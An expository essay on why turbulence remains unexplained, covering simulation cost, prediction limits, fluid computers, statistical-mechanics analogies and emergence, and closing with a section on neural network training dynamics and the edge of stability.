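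Breakdown could still matter to a theory of turbulence, because a statistical theory has to specify what it averages over. The natural choice is to pick starting flows at random and use the equations to evolve each one, but this works only if the equations determine what happens next. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* distinguishes two ways smoothness could fail: singularities might form while the later flow remains unique, or there might be several possible continuations. Ladyzhenskaya considered uniqueness the more important question. If continuations are not unique, the averages depend on a rule for choosing among them, and the Navier–Stokes equations do not contain one. OpenAI's theorem covers the flow only up to the moment of blow-up, so it does not establish which of the two cases follows.

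Regularity also directly affects the argument in the theory of intermittency that ζ_p cannot decrease as p rises. That argument needs an upper limit on speed, which the constant-density equations don't provide if their solutions can blow up. Deriving the exponents from those equations would require showing that extreme speeds are too rare to matter.

The reply shows that a complete theory can't ignore the regularity problem, but not that solving the problem would produce the theory. A proof of uniqueness would establish only that the averages exist, not what they are. The methods used in blow-up proofs may still help. These proofs contain explicit examples of large motions driving small ones, and of small motions acting back through a Reynolds stress, which is more than anyone has derived for a turbulent flow. Onsager's conjecture is a precedent, because convex integration came from pure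 mathematics and was later used to answer a question about turbulent dissipation.

That kind of benefit depends on people learning how the proofs work. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao used the Navier–Stokes problem as a case study of how an AI-generated solution could harm a field. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his thread, in which he imagined a company running an enormous search in secret and technically solving the problem, with almost no gain for mathematics. The outcome is better than that, because OpenAI published a written proof with a physical description of the vortex and its pulses. Adapting those pulses to a flow that nobody designed, if it is possible, will still require people to work slowly through the 166 pages.

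## Can computer simulation take the place of a theory?

Nobody can derive the averages of a turbulent flow from the Navier–Stokes equations, but a computer can solve the equations for one flow at a time and measure its averages. Direct numerical simulation (DNS) does this on a grid fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies. It therefore needs no eddy viscosity or fitted constants, but the number of grid points makes it difficult.

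### What a full simulation costs

The smallest eddies are about Re^(−3/4) times the size of the largest. A grid that covers the largest and still resolves the smallest therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points along each edge, and in three dimensions

number of points ≈ (Re^(3/4))³ = Re^(9/4)

A finer grid also needs shorter time steps. If the fluid crossed several cells in a single step, the program would miss what happened on the way. A cell is about L Re^(−3/4) wide and the fluid moves at about U, so following the flow for one turnover time of the largest eddies, L/U, takes about Re^(3/4) steps. The total work is the number of points times the number of steps:

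Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

Doubling the speed of a flow multiplies the work by eight.

| Flow | Re | Grid points | Points × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tap | 10⁴ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Largest simulation to date | about 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁸ |
| Tidal channel | 10⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |

Simulating the tidal channel in which Grant, Stewart and Moilliet measured the −5/3 law would take about 28,000 times as many grid points as the largest simulation, and nearly a million times as much computation. Storing the velocity at every grid point for a single moment, with four bytes for each component, would take 12 billion gigabytes.

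These estimates leave out sizable constant factors. On the largest grid, one turnover takes about 300,000 steps, roughly ten times the estimate. At 13 seconds a step, that is about 45 days of continuous running on nearly half of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

### The record runs

In 1972 Steven Orszag and G. S. Patterson simulated isotropic turbulence in a box with 32 grid points along each edge. The microscale Reynolds number was only 35, but they could compare the results with Kraichnan's direct interaction approximation. The largest simulation now has 32,768 points along each edge, as many as their entire grid had.

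| Year | Grid | Microscale Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 32³ | 35 |
| 2002 | 4,096³ | about 1,200 |
| 2015 | 8,192³ | 1,300 |
| 2024 | 32,768³ | 2,500 |

Most of these runs used the pseudo-spectral method, which Orszag helped to develop. It represents the velocity as a sum of waves, because differentiating a wave just means multiplying by its wavenumber, and finding the pressure takes only a division. Products of velocities are easier to calculate at grid points, so at every step the program converts the waves into values on the grid, multiplies them, and converts the results back. Each conversion combines values from the entire box, so thousands of processors must constantly exchange data.

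The 4,096³ run on Japan's Earth Simulator, which remained the largest for years, produced an energy spectrum slightly steeper than k^(−5/3) and supported the idea that dissipation does not depend on viscosity. *Petascale turbulence simulation using a highly parallel fast multipole method on GPUs* (2011) matched its size with a different numerical method, and *FMM-based vortex method for simulation of isotropic turbulence on GPUs* (Yokota, 2011) compared that method with the spectral one on a smaller grid. Such comparisons help separate real features of a flow from numerical errors. The 8,192³ run in 2015 showed bursts of dissipation tens of thousands of times stronger than the mean.

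Simulations reached 35 trillion grid points on the Frontier supercomputer, using a program described in *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024). One long run would have taken too much computer time, so the team averaged over short runs. *Forced isotropic turbulence at Taylor-scale Reynolds number 2500* (Yeung, Ravikumar and Uma-Vaideswaran) uses the data to study structure functions and the acceleration of the fluid. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026) presents the work as a test of long-held theories. The simulations give better measurements of intermittency, but no one has yet derived the exponents.

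### Lorenz's finite horizon

A simulation also needs a starting state, and nobody can measure one exactly. In an ordinary chaotic system, a small error δ₀ grows as δ₀e^(λt), so it reaches a tolerable limit Δ after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measuring the initial state extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so in principle a forecast could reach as far ahead as one liked. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in a fluid with many scales of motion, two nearly identical states would become as different as two random ones within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and explains the reasoning behind it.

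An error in eddies of one size changes how they push on eddies twice as large, and spoils the prediction of those larger eddies within about one of their turnover times. In K41 these times add up to a finite total, as they do for energy passing down the cascade, so an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest eddies after about 2.7 of their turnover times.

Take the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, with a dissipation rate of 0.04 W/kg. Its largest eddies move at about 3.4 m/s and turn over in five minutes, so the horizon is about 13 minutes. Measuring the wind perfectly down to eddies of 1 metre, instead of 125 metres, would add two minutes to the forecast. Continuing down to 1 millimetre would add five seconds. (Weather systems are much larger and last much longer than these gusts, which is why forecasts of them can be useful for days.)

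Below the size of the smallest eddies, about half a millimetre here, errors grow exponentially again, so a more accurate measurement does let us forecast further ahead. But the errors grow by a factor of e every fiftieth of a second, so forecasting one more minute would require a measurement error about 10^1,300 times smaller.

The argument depends on the energy spectrum. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's general formula, in which the time at each scale is proportional to k^((n−3)/2) for a spectrum that falls as k^(−n). The sum of these times is finite only if n is below 3. With n = 3, each halving of the initial error's size would extend the forecast by the same amount of time.

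Lorenz calculated error growth with a closure model of two-dimensional flow rather than deriving his result from the Navier–Stokes equations. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* treats a finite prediction horizon for the full equations as unproved. Simulations support the reasoning, though. Valadão and colleagues cite work on three-dimensional turbulence in which a velocity error of size δ grows at a rate of about ε/δ², whatever the Reynolds number.

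### Thermal noise

Even a perfect measurement would not remove every error, because molecules keep jostling the fluid. Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz represented this effect by adding a random stress, whose strength depends on the temperature, to the Navier–Stokes equations. In the same layer of air, the stress moves a patch half a millimetre wide at a random speed of roughly 5 micrometres per second, while the smallest eddies move at about 3 centimetres per second. The disturbance grows exponentially and reaches the eddies' speed in about a fifth of a second. It can then spread to larger and larger eddies, as in Lorenz's argument.

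Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, followed this climb in a shell model. They ran the model many times from the same starting state with different random noise. As the Reynolds number rose, the spread of velocities at a given scale settled to a fixed distribution, which was the same for two kinds of noise. The direct effect of the noise at that scale was at least 10,000 times smaller than the spread. For eddies of size ℓ larger than about 10 centimetres, complete randomisation took

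t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

That is 2 seconds for a 10-centimetre eddy and 17 minutes for a kilometre-sized one, or 3.4 turnover times.

Two dust grains drifting in the flow show why the spread need not vanish with the noise. In K41 they separate at a speed proportional to the cube root of their distance r. In suitable units, dr/dt = r^(1/3), and the solution from a starting distance r₀ satisfies

r^(2/3) = r₀^(2/3) + 2t/3

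As the starting distance r₀ shrinks to zero, the distance at time t approaches (2t/3)^(3/2), not zero. Yet grains that start at the same point could also stay together forever, since r = 0 solves the equation. The slightest push determines which outcome occurs. Physicists use the term "spontaneous stochasticity" for randomness that remains as both noise and viscosity go to zero.

Bandak and colleagues acknowledge that whether it occurs in real fluids is still an open question. They used a shell model, which has no geometry, because simulations of the full equations with thermal noise reach far too low a Reynolds number. They also started the model from velocities that were already rough. If the velocities were smooth at the start and there were no viscosity, a singularity would have to form first.

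If the result carries over, the Navier–Stokes equations without noise cannot predict the course of a particular gust for more than a few turnovers. They still seem able to predict the flow's statistics over most of the range of eddy sizes, because the final distribution does not depend on the details of the noise. In the noisy shell model of Valadão and colleagues, the exponents in the inertial range stayed the same, and only motions well below the smallest eddies changed. Noise may matter more at the small scales of some real flows. *Molecular Fluctuations Inhibit Intermittency in Compressible Turbulence* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title from simulations on Frontier.

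### Flows that can compute

Logic also limits prediction. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether such a machine will ever stop. If a fluid can imitate every Turing machine, some questions about the fluid's future are also undecidable.

Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, designed a steady flow of this kind, without viscosity. They encode the tape as the position of a fluid particle on a disk. The symbols on one side of the reading head become the base-3 digits of one coordinate, and those on the other side become the base-3 digits of the second. Moving the tape by one cell multiplies one coordinate by 3 and divides the other by 3, apart from a shift, so areas stay the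 same. The particle circles through a ring, and each return to the disk completes one step of the calculation. The particle enters a chosen region if and only if the machine stops.

The velocity at each point of this flow never changes, so there is no turbulence. It is undecidable whether a particle from a given starting point ever reaches the chosen region. The flow also needs a curved space with specially designed distances. The same group found examples in ordinary space, but *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) calls them non-physical because their energy is infinite.

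Viscosity stops the original machine because the speed decays as e^(−νt), so a particle covers only a finite length of its path and completes finitely many steps. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, avoid this by using flows on other curved spaces, chosen so that the viscous term is exactly zero at any viscosity. They leave open whether viscous flows that change in time can also compute. One group of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 claims universal computation in forced Navier–Stokes flows. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, lists the claim but did not verify the proof, and nobody had refereed the manuscripts when Xie wrote.

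All these machines need more precision than is practical. On a disk one metre across, the 21st digit of a coordinate in base 3 corresponds to about the width of an atom. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved that even a little noise can stop a system from imitating Turing machines and can make its long-term statistics computable. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result about statistics to a class of systems with infinitely many variables. Noise can therefore make averages computable even though it ruins the forecast of a single path. The existence of fluid computers gives no reason to think that a statistical theory is impossible, although these theorems do not make the averages of a turbulent flow easy to calculate.

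### Forecasts without solving the equations

Weather services have solved approximate equations of motion since the 1950s, using subgrid models for eddies too small for the grid to resolve. They can now also forecast with machine learning. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its learned model, AIFS, operationally on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version followed on 1 July, producing 51 forecasts to represent the uncertainty, much as conventional ensembles do.

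A learned model contains no explicit equation of motion. Its designers adjust its parameters until it reproduces how the atmosphere changed in the past. Engineers relied on Bossut's and Du Buat's measurements in much the same way.

The equations still contribute indirectly to learned weather models. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) notes that most of these models train on reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with physics-based simulations. It suggests adding simulated data for future climates, which have no historical record. It also lists interpretability as a major challenge. A good forecast from such a model is evidence that the weather contains learnable regularities, but it does not show how they follow from the Navier–Stokes equations.

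### Is a complete simulation an explanation?

Direct numerical simulation (DNS) has a better claim to explain turbulence than a learned forecast does, because it starts from the equations and adds no assumptions about eddies. If explaining a fact means deducing it from known laws, a simulation that produces the observed exponents explains them, apart from numerical error. It also shows that the equations aren't missing any physics needed to produce turbulence.

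Simulations also allow experiments that no laboratory could perform. For example, simulating Couette flow without its slanting bands helped to identify a cause of directed percolation.

But researchers found the cause by comparing two simulations with a question in mind. One run, however complete, gives the result for one flow at one Reynolds number. Simulating laminar flow in a few tubes would give the discharge for each of those tubes, whereas the derivation on paper gives the fourth-power law for every width and shows that the law comes from a larger cross-section combined with a faster flow.

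Without such a derivation for turbulence, simulations cannot settle whether dissipation eventually stops depending on viscosity, because the answer concerns Reynolds numbers too high to simulate. A table of exponents ζ_p also doesn't show why they have those values, or whether they would stay the same at a Reynolds number a thousand times higher. A larger computer would extend the table, but the computation required grows as Re³.

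## In what sense is turbulence unexplained?

Physicists often call turbulence the last unsolved problem of classical physics, although they can measure it, simulate it and help build aircraft that fly through it. They disagree about what the problem is, so a result that one physicist considers a solution might not answer another's question.

### Where the reputation comes from

Writers who call turbulence unsolved usually cite Richard Feynman. In *The Relation of Physics to Other Sciences*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, he described a problem "common to many fields, that is very old, and that has not been solved": the analysis of "circulating or turbulent fluids" (quoted in Johnson, 2021, *The squeezes, stretches, and whirls of turbulence*). *Have we figured out how to analyze turbulent fluids?* (2016) reproduces his example of a star. Physicists can deduce when its gas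 will start to convect, but not what happens after that.

People also attribute a blunter line to him: "Turbulence is the most important unsolved problem of classical physics." The website Today in Science History credits it to the *Lectures* without giving a page. It is probably a paraphrase, because in the passage about old problems he does not rank turbulence above the others.

Feynman explained more fully what he thought was missing in the second volume, where he hoped for "a method of understanding the qualitative content of equations" (a passage the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld uses in his lecture slides). People know about vortex streets and turbulent wakes from experiments, and nobody could have found them by inspecting the equations. Another of Feynman's examples was the flow between rotating cylinders, where turbulence can form a spiral stripe like the one on a barber's pole. By this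 standard, even a perfect table of exponents would not be enough, because we would still need to be able to see from the equations that the stripe would form.

The other famous remark is a joke in which an old physicist hopes to learn about quantum electrodynamics and turbulence in heaven, but is optimistic only about quantum electrodynamics. Different versions name the physicist as Horace Lamb, Werner Heisenberg or Albert Einstein. Today in Science History's *Turbulent Quotes* dates Lamb's version to a 1932 speech, but takes it from a 1989 magazine article, and gives no specific source for Heisenberg's. Lamb had reason to say it, since he was in his eighties in 1932 and had refereed both Reynolds's averaged equations and Taylor's paper on rotating cylinders.

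Falkovich and Sreenivasan (2006), in *Lessons from hydrodynamic turbulence*, call such talk trite and complain that it warns young scientists off the subject.

### What would count as a solution?

The strictest standard for explaining turbulence is to predict from the equations, in detail, how a fluid will move under any conditions. An essay republished by Pocket uses this standard to explain why many physicists consider turbulence unsolved. But if Lorenz was right that errors in the smallest eddies reach the largest within a few turnover times, no theory could meet it. The essay also reports the opposite view, that turbulence is already solved in principle because Newton's laws are known and the rest is detail. On that view, turbulence would have been solved when Stokes published his equations in 1845, before anyone could calculate the pressure loss in a water main.

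Goldenfeld posed a more modest question in a public lecture described in KITP's *turbulence mixes particles and physicists*. He imagined pushing water through a very long pipe at high speed and asked how much pressure this would take. Nobody can calculate this from first principles, though it is easy for slow water or honey.

Mark Nelkin, one of the inventors of the β-model, suggested in *Resource Letter TF-1* that turbulence is unsolved in the sense that physicists have no clear physical understanding of what they observe. He compared two older problems. The theory of critical points, such as the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, had a breakthrough. The theory of liquids had none, but as computers reproduced the most important measurements, physicists gradually came to regard it as solved. Nelkin thought the same might happen with turbulence. Simulations have since reproduced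 much of what experimenters measure, but turbulence is still regarded as unsolved.

Others deny that there is a single problem. Falkovich and Sreenivasan compare demanding one complete solution to demanding a first-principles account of every complex atom and molecule, a standard by which quantum mechanics would also be unsolved. *The State of the Art in Hydrodynamic Turbulence* (Procaccia and Sreenivasan, 2007) treats anomalous exponents, turbulence that differs between directions, and flow near walls as separate topics. This view fits the record better than the single-problem view, because Taylor's vortices and the four-fifths law have been derived, while the exponents ζ_p and the threshold Reynolds number of 2,040 for pipe flow have not.

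Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a solution to turbulence. In 2001, John Lumley and Akiva Yaglom reviewed a century of research and concluded that turbulence studies were "still in their infancy", with very few great hypotheses. *What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?* (2024) quotes them and replies that researchers first need to agree on what the problem is, and perhaps to accept an approximate solution, as they do for other systems with many strongly interacting parts. *Statistical Properties of Turbulence* (2009) also says it is hard to state what a solution would be. A 2025 review by Sreenivasan and Jörg Schumacher is titled "What is the turbulence problem, and when may we regard it as solved?" Without an agreed answer, it is harder to judge papers such as *Geometric Solution of Turbulence as Diffusion in Loop Space* (2025).

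### Why the methods for gases fail

Goldenfeld and Falkovich both approach turbulence through statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of large systems from the probabilities of their microscopic states. Its standard success is a gas in equilibrium. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but at temperature T the probability of any state with energy E is proportional to

e^(−E/k_BT)

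where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Averaging with these probabilities gives a mean kinetic energy of (3/2)k_BT per molecule, and for N molecules in a volume V a pressure of Nk_BT/V. Nobody has to follow a single collision.

The same approach starts badly for a turbulent fluid. *Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics for stationary turbulent dispersion* (2021) describes the usual starting point, which is to assume that a frictionless fluid settles into thermal equilibrium. If a finite number of waves represents the flow, each wave then has the same average energy. In three dimensions the number of waves with wavenumber near k grows as k², so the spectrum is

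E(k) ∝ k²

In experiments, the energy spectrum falls roughly as k^(−5/3), so it drops about 46-fold when k increases tenfold, while the equilibrium spectrum rises a hundredfold. According to Falkovich and Sreenivasan, the two differ because energy is shared equally among all scales in equilibrium but passes through the inertial range at a constant rate in turbulence. Nobody has found a formula like e^(−E/k_BT) for turbulence.

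Equilibrium theory works better in two dimensions. A frictionless two-dimensional fluid conserves enstrophy, the total squared rate of spin, as well as energy, and Onsager showed in 1949 that at high energy the motion must then gather in the largest eddies. Real two-dimensional turbulence also passes energy towards larger scales.

A dilute gas is also easier to analyze than turbulence. Collisions between three molecules are rare, so physicists can start with pairs and add the rest as small corrections. In the Navier–Stokes equations, treating the transport term as a small correction works for honey but not for an open tap, where Re is large. Although 1/Re is then small, setting it to zero leaves Euler's equations, whose rough solutions are no easier to understand.

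A gas also has a gap between scales. Molecules travel such short distances between collisions that a theory of the flow can average over them. In turbulence, as Sreenivasan (1999) writes in *Fluid turbulence*, many length scales are active at once and strongly coupled, so there is no obvious scale at which to separate the motions to average over from those to keep.

### Theories that succeeded without these advantages

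Goldenfeld and Hong-Yan Shih ask in *Turbulence as a problem in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* why physicists have solved the problem of critical points but not turbulence. At its critical point, about 770 °C, iron contains patches of every size in which the atoms are aligned, so there is no gap between scales. The critical-point problem also has no obvious small parameter.

Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966 to replace groups of atoms with single blocks and repeat. A chain of atoms, each pointing up or down, shows how this works. Let K measure how strongly neighbours tend to align. Averaging over every second atom leaves a chain of the same kind, with twice the spacing and a new coupling K′:

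tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If tanh K starts at 0.9, repeated averaging reduces it to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and then 0.03. After five steps, the remaining atoms are 32 places apart in the original chain and barely influence one another.

In two or three dimensions, each round of averaging produces new couplings, which resembles the closure problem. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson found how to follow the couplings from one round to the next. Near the critical point, most of them shrink toward zero with repeated averaging, so the exponents depend on only a few. He and Michael Fisher also treated the number of dimensions as a variable and expanded in its distance from four, which served as a small parameter.

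A theory is therefore possible without a gap between scales or an obvious small parameter. But a magnet at its critical point is in equilibrium, so Wilson could start from the Boltzmann factor e^(−E/k_BT).

Theories also exist for systems with a constant flow of energy. In the 1960s, Vladimir Zakharov derived spectra for systems of weak waves that pass energy from one scale to another, as waves on the sea do. Because each wave changes only slightly during one period, the averaged equations close.

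The hardest comparison is the Burgers equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

which is the Navier–Stokes equation in one dimension without pressure. Fast fluid catches up with slow fluid and forms shocks, which are steep steps in velocity. If the steps have height J and lie a distance ℓ apart on average, the chance that one lies between two points a small distance x apart is x/ℓ. For p above 1, the structure functions are therefore about

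⟨|δu|^p⟩ ≈ J^p x/ℓ

Every exponent is 1, whereas K41's reasoning would give p/3, which is 2 at p = 6. The table compares these cases with turbulence.

| System | Known probabilities | Small parameter | Gap between scales | Constant flow of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute gas in equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magnet at its critical point | Yes | Hidden | No | No |
| Weak waves | No | Yes | No | Yes |
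| Burgers equation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Turbulence | No | No | No | Yes |

The Burgers equation presents the same obstacles as turbulence and still has a theory, so these obstacles do not make a theory impossible. They rule out the general methods, so physicists have to find a special feature of the particular system. For the Burgers equation, that feature was the shocks, which are easy to recognise and account for all the dissipation as viscosity goes to zero. A change of variables also makes the equation linear. Nobody has yet established which structures play the same role in a turbulent flow, and pressure connects any such structure to the rest of the fluid.

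Falkovich and Sreenivasan compare the Burgers equation and Kraichnan's model of a dye with the Ising model, a simplified magnet that Onsager solved exactly. Onsager's solution helped convince physicists that Landau's theory of critical points was inadequate, and the two fluid models have helped convince them that Kolmogorov's dimensional reasoning is inadequate too. Neither fluid model gives the exponents for real turbulence.

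### Pipe friction without a full derivation

Goldenfeld and Shih use the history of magnetism as a guide to working without the missing derivation. Before Kadanoff and Wilson's work, Benjamin Widom noticed that near a critical point the magnetisation depends, apart from an overall factor, on a single combination of the temperature and the external magnetic field. Goldenfeld and Shih look for a similar rule in Nikuradse's 1933 pipe measurements.

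Let f be the pressure loss over one diameter of pipe divided by ρU², and let s be the size of the sand grains on the wall. In smooth pipes, f falls as Re^(−1/4). In rough pipes at high Re, it settles at a value proportional to (s/D)^(1/3). A single formula covers both:

f = Re^(−1/4) F((s/D) Re^(3/4))

The function F is unknown, but the formula still makes predictions. A pipe with grains a thousandth of its diameter at Re = 1,000,000 has the same value of (s/D) Re^(3/4) as a pipe with grains a hundredth of its diameter at Re = 46,000, so the rougher pipe should have 2.2 times the friction factor. When Goldenfeld replotted Nikuradse's data this way, the separate curves nearly merged into one.

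Gustavo Gioia and Pinaki Chakraborty used K41 to give a rough explanation. They assumed that f is proportional to the speed, relative to U, of the eddies that carry momentum to the wall, and that these eddies are about as large as the grains. Under K41, their relative speed is the cube root of their relative size, or (s/D)^(1/3). If the wall is smooth, the smallest eddies in the flow carry the momentum instead. Their relative size is Re^(−3/4), so their relative speed is Re^(−1/4).

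The argument also predicts that changing the energy spectrum changes the friction. Soap films, which are nearly two-dimensional, can have spectra of either k^(−5/3) or k^(−3). The friction should fall as Re^(−1/4) for the first and Re^(−1/2) for the second, and experiments found both. This is good evidence for a link between small eddies and drag, because the usual theory of flow near walls does not connect the spectrum with friction.

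The match with Nikuradse's data is imperfect, which Goldenfeld and Shih attribute to intermittency. The best fit adds 0.02 to the exponent of the second-order structure function, raising it to about 0.69. The blog post *is turbulence research still in its infancy* (2021) objects that such corrections introduce a power of L, the size of the largest eddies, into the energy spectrum, so the spectrum would go to zero or infinity as L grows without limit.

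A length far outside the range of interest can affect an exponent, as it does in magnets. At the critical point, correlations between atoms vary as k^(−2)(kℓ)^η, where ℓ is now the spacing between atoms and η is a small exponent. The patches of aligned atoms are enormously larger than ℓ, yet ℓ remains in the formula. This does not prove that the same thing happens in turbulence.

Goldenfeld and Shih admit that the argument about momentum is too simple, and that nobody has completed a calculation like Wilson's for pipe friction. The smooth-pipe law also can't hold at every Re if the logarithmic law of the wall is correct, because the logarithmic law doesn't give a fixed power. Since F is unknown, the answer to Goldenfeld's question about the water pipe still contains measured numbers.

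### Emergence and universality

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean we can reconstruct the world from them. Each level of organisation needs its own concepts, often because a large system loses a symmetry that its laws have. Turbulence similarly loses the symmetry between forward and backward time. In a frictionless fluid, the equations imply that a smooth flow would retrace its path if every velocity were reversed. Reversal changes the sign of the third-order structure function S₃, so a flow with no preferred direction of time would have S₃ = 0, which the four-fifths law rules out. Falkovich and Sreenivasan stress that this asymmetry persists as viscosity goes to zero, provided that dissipation also persists, and that a trained eye could recognise a film of turbulence played backwards.

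Anderson's account fits turbulence, but it fits chemistry and biology just as well. It does not explain why physicists could derive the pressure of a gas but not the pressure loss in turbulent pipe flow.

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more precise definition, in which a property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. His examples included the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. One generally has to run the game to learn whether a starting pattern will grow for ever.

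The fate of a single puff in a pipe seems to fit this definition. The claim that averages also fit it is much stronger than the evidence, because it means that no shorter derivation exists, not merely that nobody has found one. The four-fifths law describes an average and has a short derivation. The exponents for Kraichnan's dye had none until 1995. For some questions about flows specially designed to act as computers, there is provably no general shortcut, but nobody has proved this for ζ_p.

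Robert Batterman, another philosopher, notes that very different systems can behave alike. A liquid at the point where it becomes indistinguishable from its vapour has the same critical exponents as certain magnets. Simulating each system separately could reproduce the exponents without showing why they agree. For Batterman, explaining the agreement means showing that the differences between the systems do not affect the exponents, as Wilson's method does.

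Goldenfeld and Shih take a similar view of how turbulence begins in a pipe. They write that deriving a large-scale theory from the microscopic one is "neither necessary nor desirable". A derivation would need a small parameter and would hold only where that parameter is small. For example, one can derive the Navier–Stokes equations from the theory of a dilute gas, but the equations also describe water, which is not dilute.

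Goldenfeld, Shih and a colleague instead used simulations to find which quantities a large-scale theory of pipe flow should include. They found that turbulence drives a flow around the pipe's axis, which weakens the turbulence and then fades, allowing the turbulence to recover. Predator and prey populations follow the same cycle. Symmetry largely fixes the form of the equations for the turbulence and the flow it drives, and near the threshold these equations behave like directed percolation. Their coefficients do not affect the critical exponents, so the exponents can be predicted without deriving the coefficients.

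Batterman's account therefore fits the transition better than Bedau's or Anderson's, although it took a simulation to find the flow around the axis. His account also leaves out numbers that engineers need and that depend on the details, such as the threshold of 2,040.

Measurements of fully developed turbulence show that small eddies behave nearly alike in tidal channels, wind tunnels and the atmosphere. According to the same account, no one has shown from the equations why the differences between these flows matter so little. Small scales are not always independent of the forcing, even in models that can be solved. In the Burgers equation, the exponents of the structure functions are universal, but their coefficients depend on how the force stirs the fluid. Falkovich's June 2025 slides, *Turbulence*, still list as an open question whether developed turbulence falls into universality classes,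 as magnets and liquids do.

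## What do the known equations of neural network training leave unexplained?

People know the exact rule by which a neural network changes during training, because they wrote it. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training changes the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers can derive some features of training from the rule, including the average path a small network takes. But to learn what a large network can do, they mostly have to train and test it.

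### The training rule

Let w stand for all the parameters together. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network does on the training examples, for instance by the average squared error of its outputs. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. (It has nothing to do with the smallest eddy size, which also goes by η.)

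A network with only two parameters, a and b, shows the rule at work. Its output for an input x is abx, and the only training example asks for an output of 1 when the input is 1. The loss is then

L = ½(ab − 1)²

and its gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. If a = 0.5, b = 1 and η = 0.1, one step changes a to 0.55 and b to 1.025, and the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.095.

Large networks apply much the same rule to billions of parameters. Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and many use adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. The program contains all these details. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exposes the "equations of motion" directly, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. *Thoughts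 on learning mechanics*, a commentary by a researcher in the area, calls this the opposite of physics, where people usually find special cases before the general law. Newton's second law, for example, came before relativity.

The training rule contains no term for grammar or arithmetic, and nobody can yet use it to predict which abilities a large network will acquire, when they will appear or how the network will carry them out. People train networks to tell dogs from cats because nobody can write by hand a formula that does it from the pixels.

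Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the insides of trained networks to find out how they work. In language models they found induction heads, components that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They also found that small networks that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face represented the numbers as waves. Some of these mechanisms form suddenly during training. Theorists analysed both examples in simplified models only after they had been discovered.

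Simon and colleagues say the difficulty arises because the parameters all affect one another, the equations are nonlinear, and the training data have no simple description.

### The edge of stability

Even the size of a safe step turned out to be hard to understand. For the one-parameter loss L = ½Sx², which has constant curvature S, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. The next table uses η = 0.01 and starts at x = 1.

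| Curvature S | Multiplier per step | Size of x after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 250 | −1.5 | 58 |

When S exceeds 2/η, here 200, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before, and x grows without limit.

The curvature of a real network's loss varies with direction and from place to place. The sharpness S(w) is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Equally good solutions can differ greatly in sharpness. In the two-parameter network, any a and b with ab = 1 fit the example perfectly, and the sharpness there is a² + b², which is 2 for a = b = 1 but about 100 for a = 10 and b = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent could settle at the first solution but not the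 second.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that the sharpness usually exceeds 2/η at some point in training, contrary to what standard theory assumed. Training tends to increase the sharpness, a tendency called progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200, the sharpness rose past 200 and the parameters began to oscillate, but training did not diverge. The sharpness then hovered around 200 while the loss kept falling over the long run. Lowering the learning rate partway through training made the sharpness immediately start rising again until it reached the new, higher limit.

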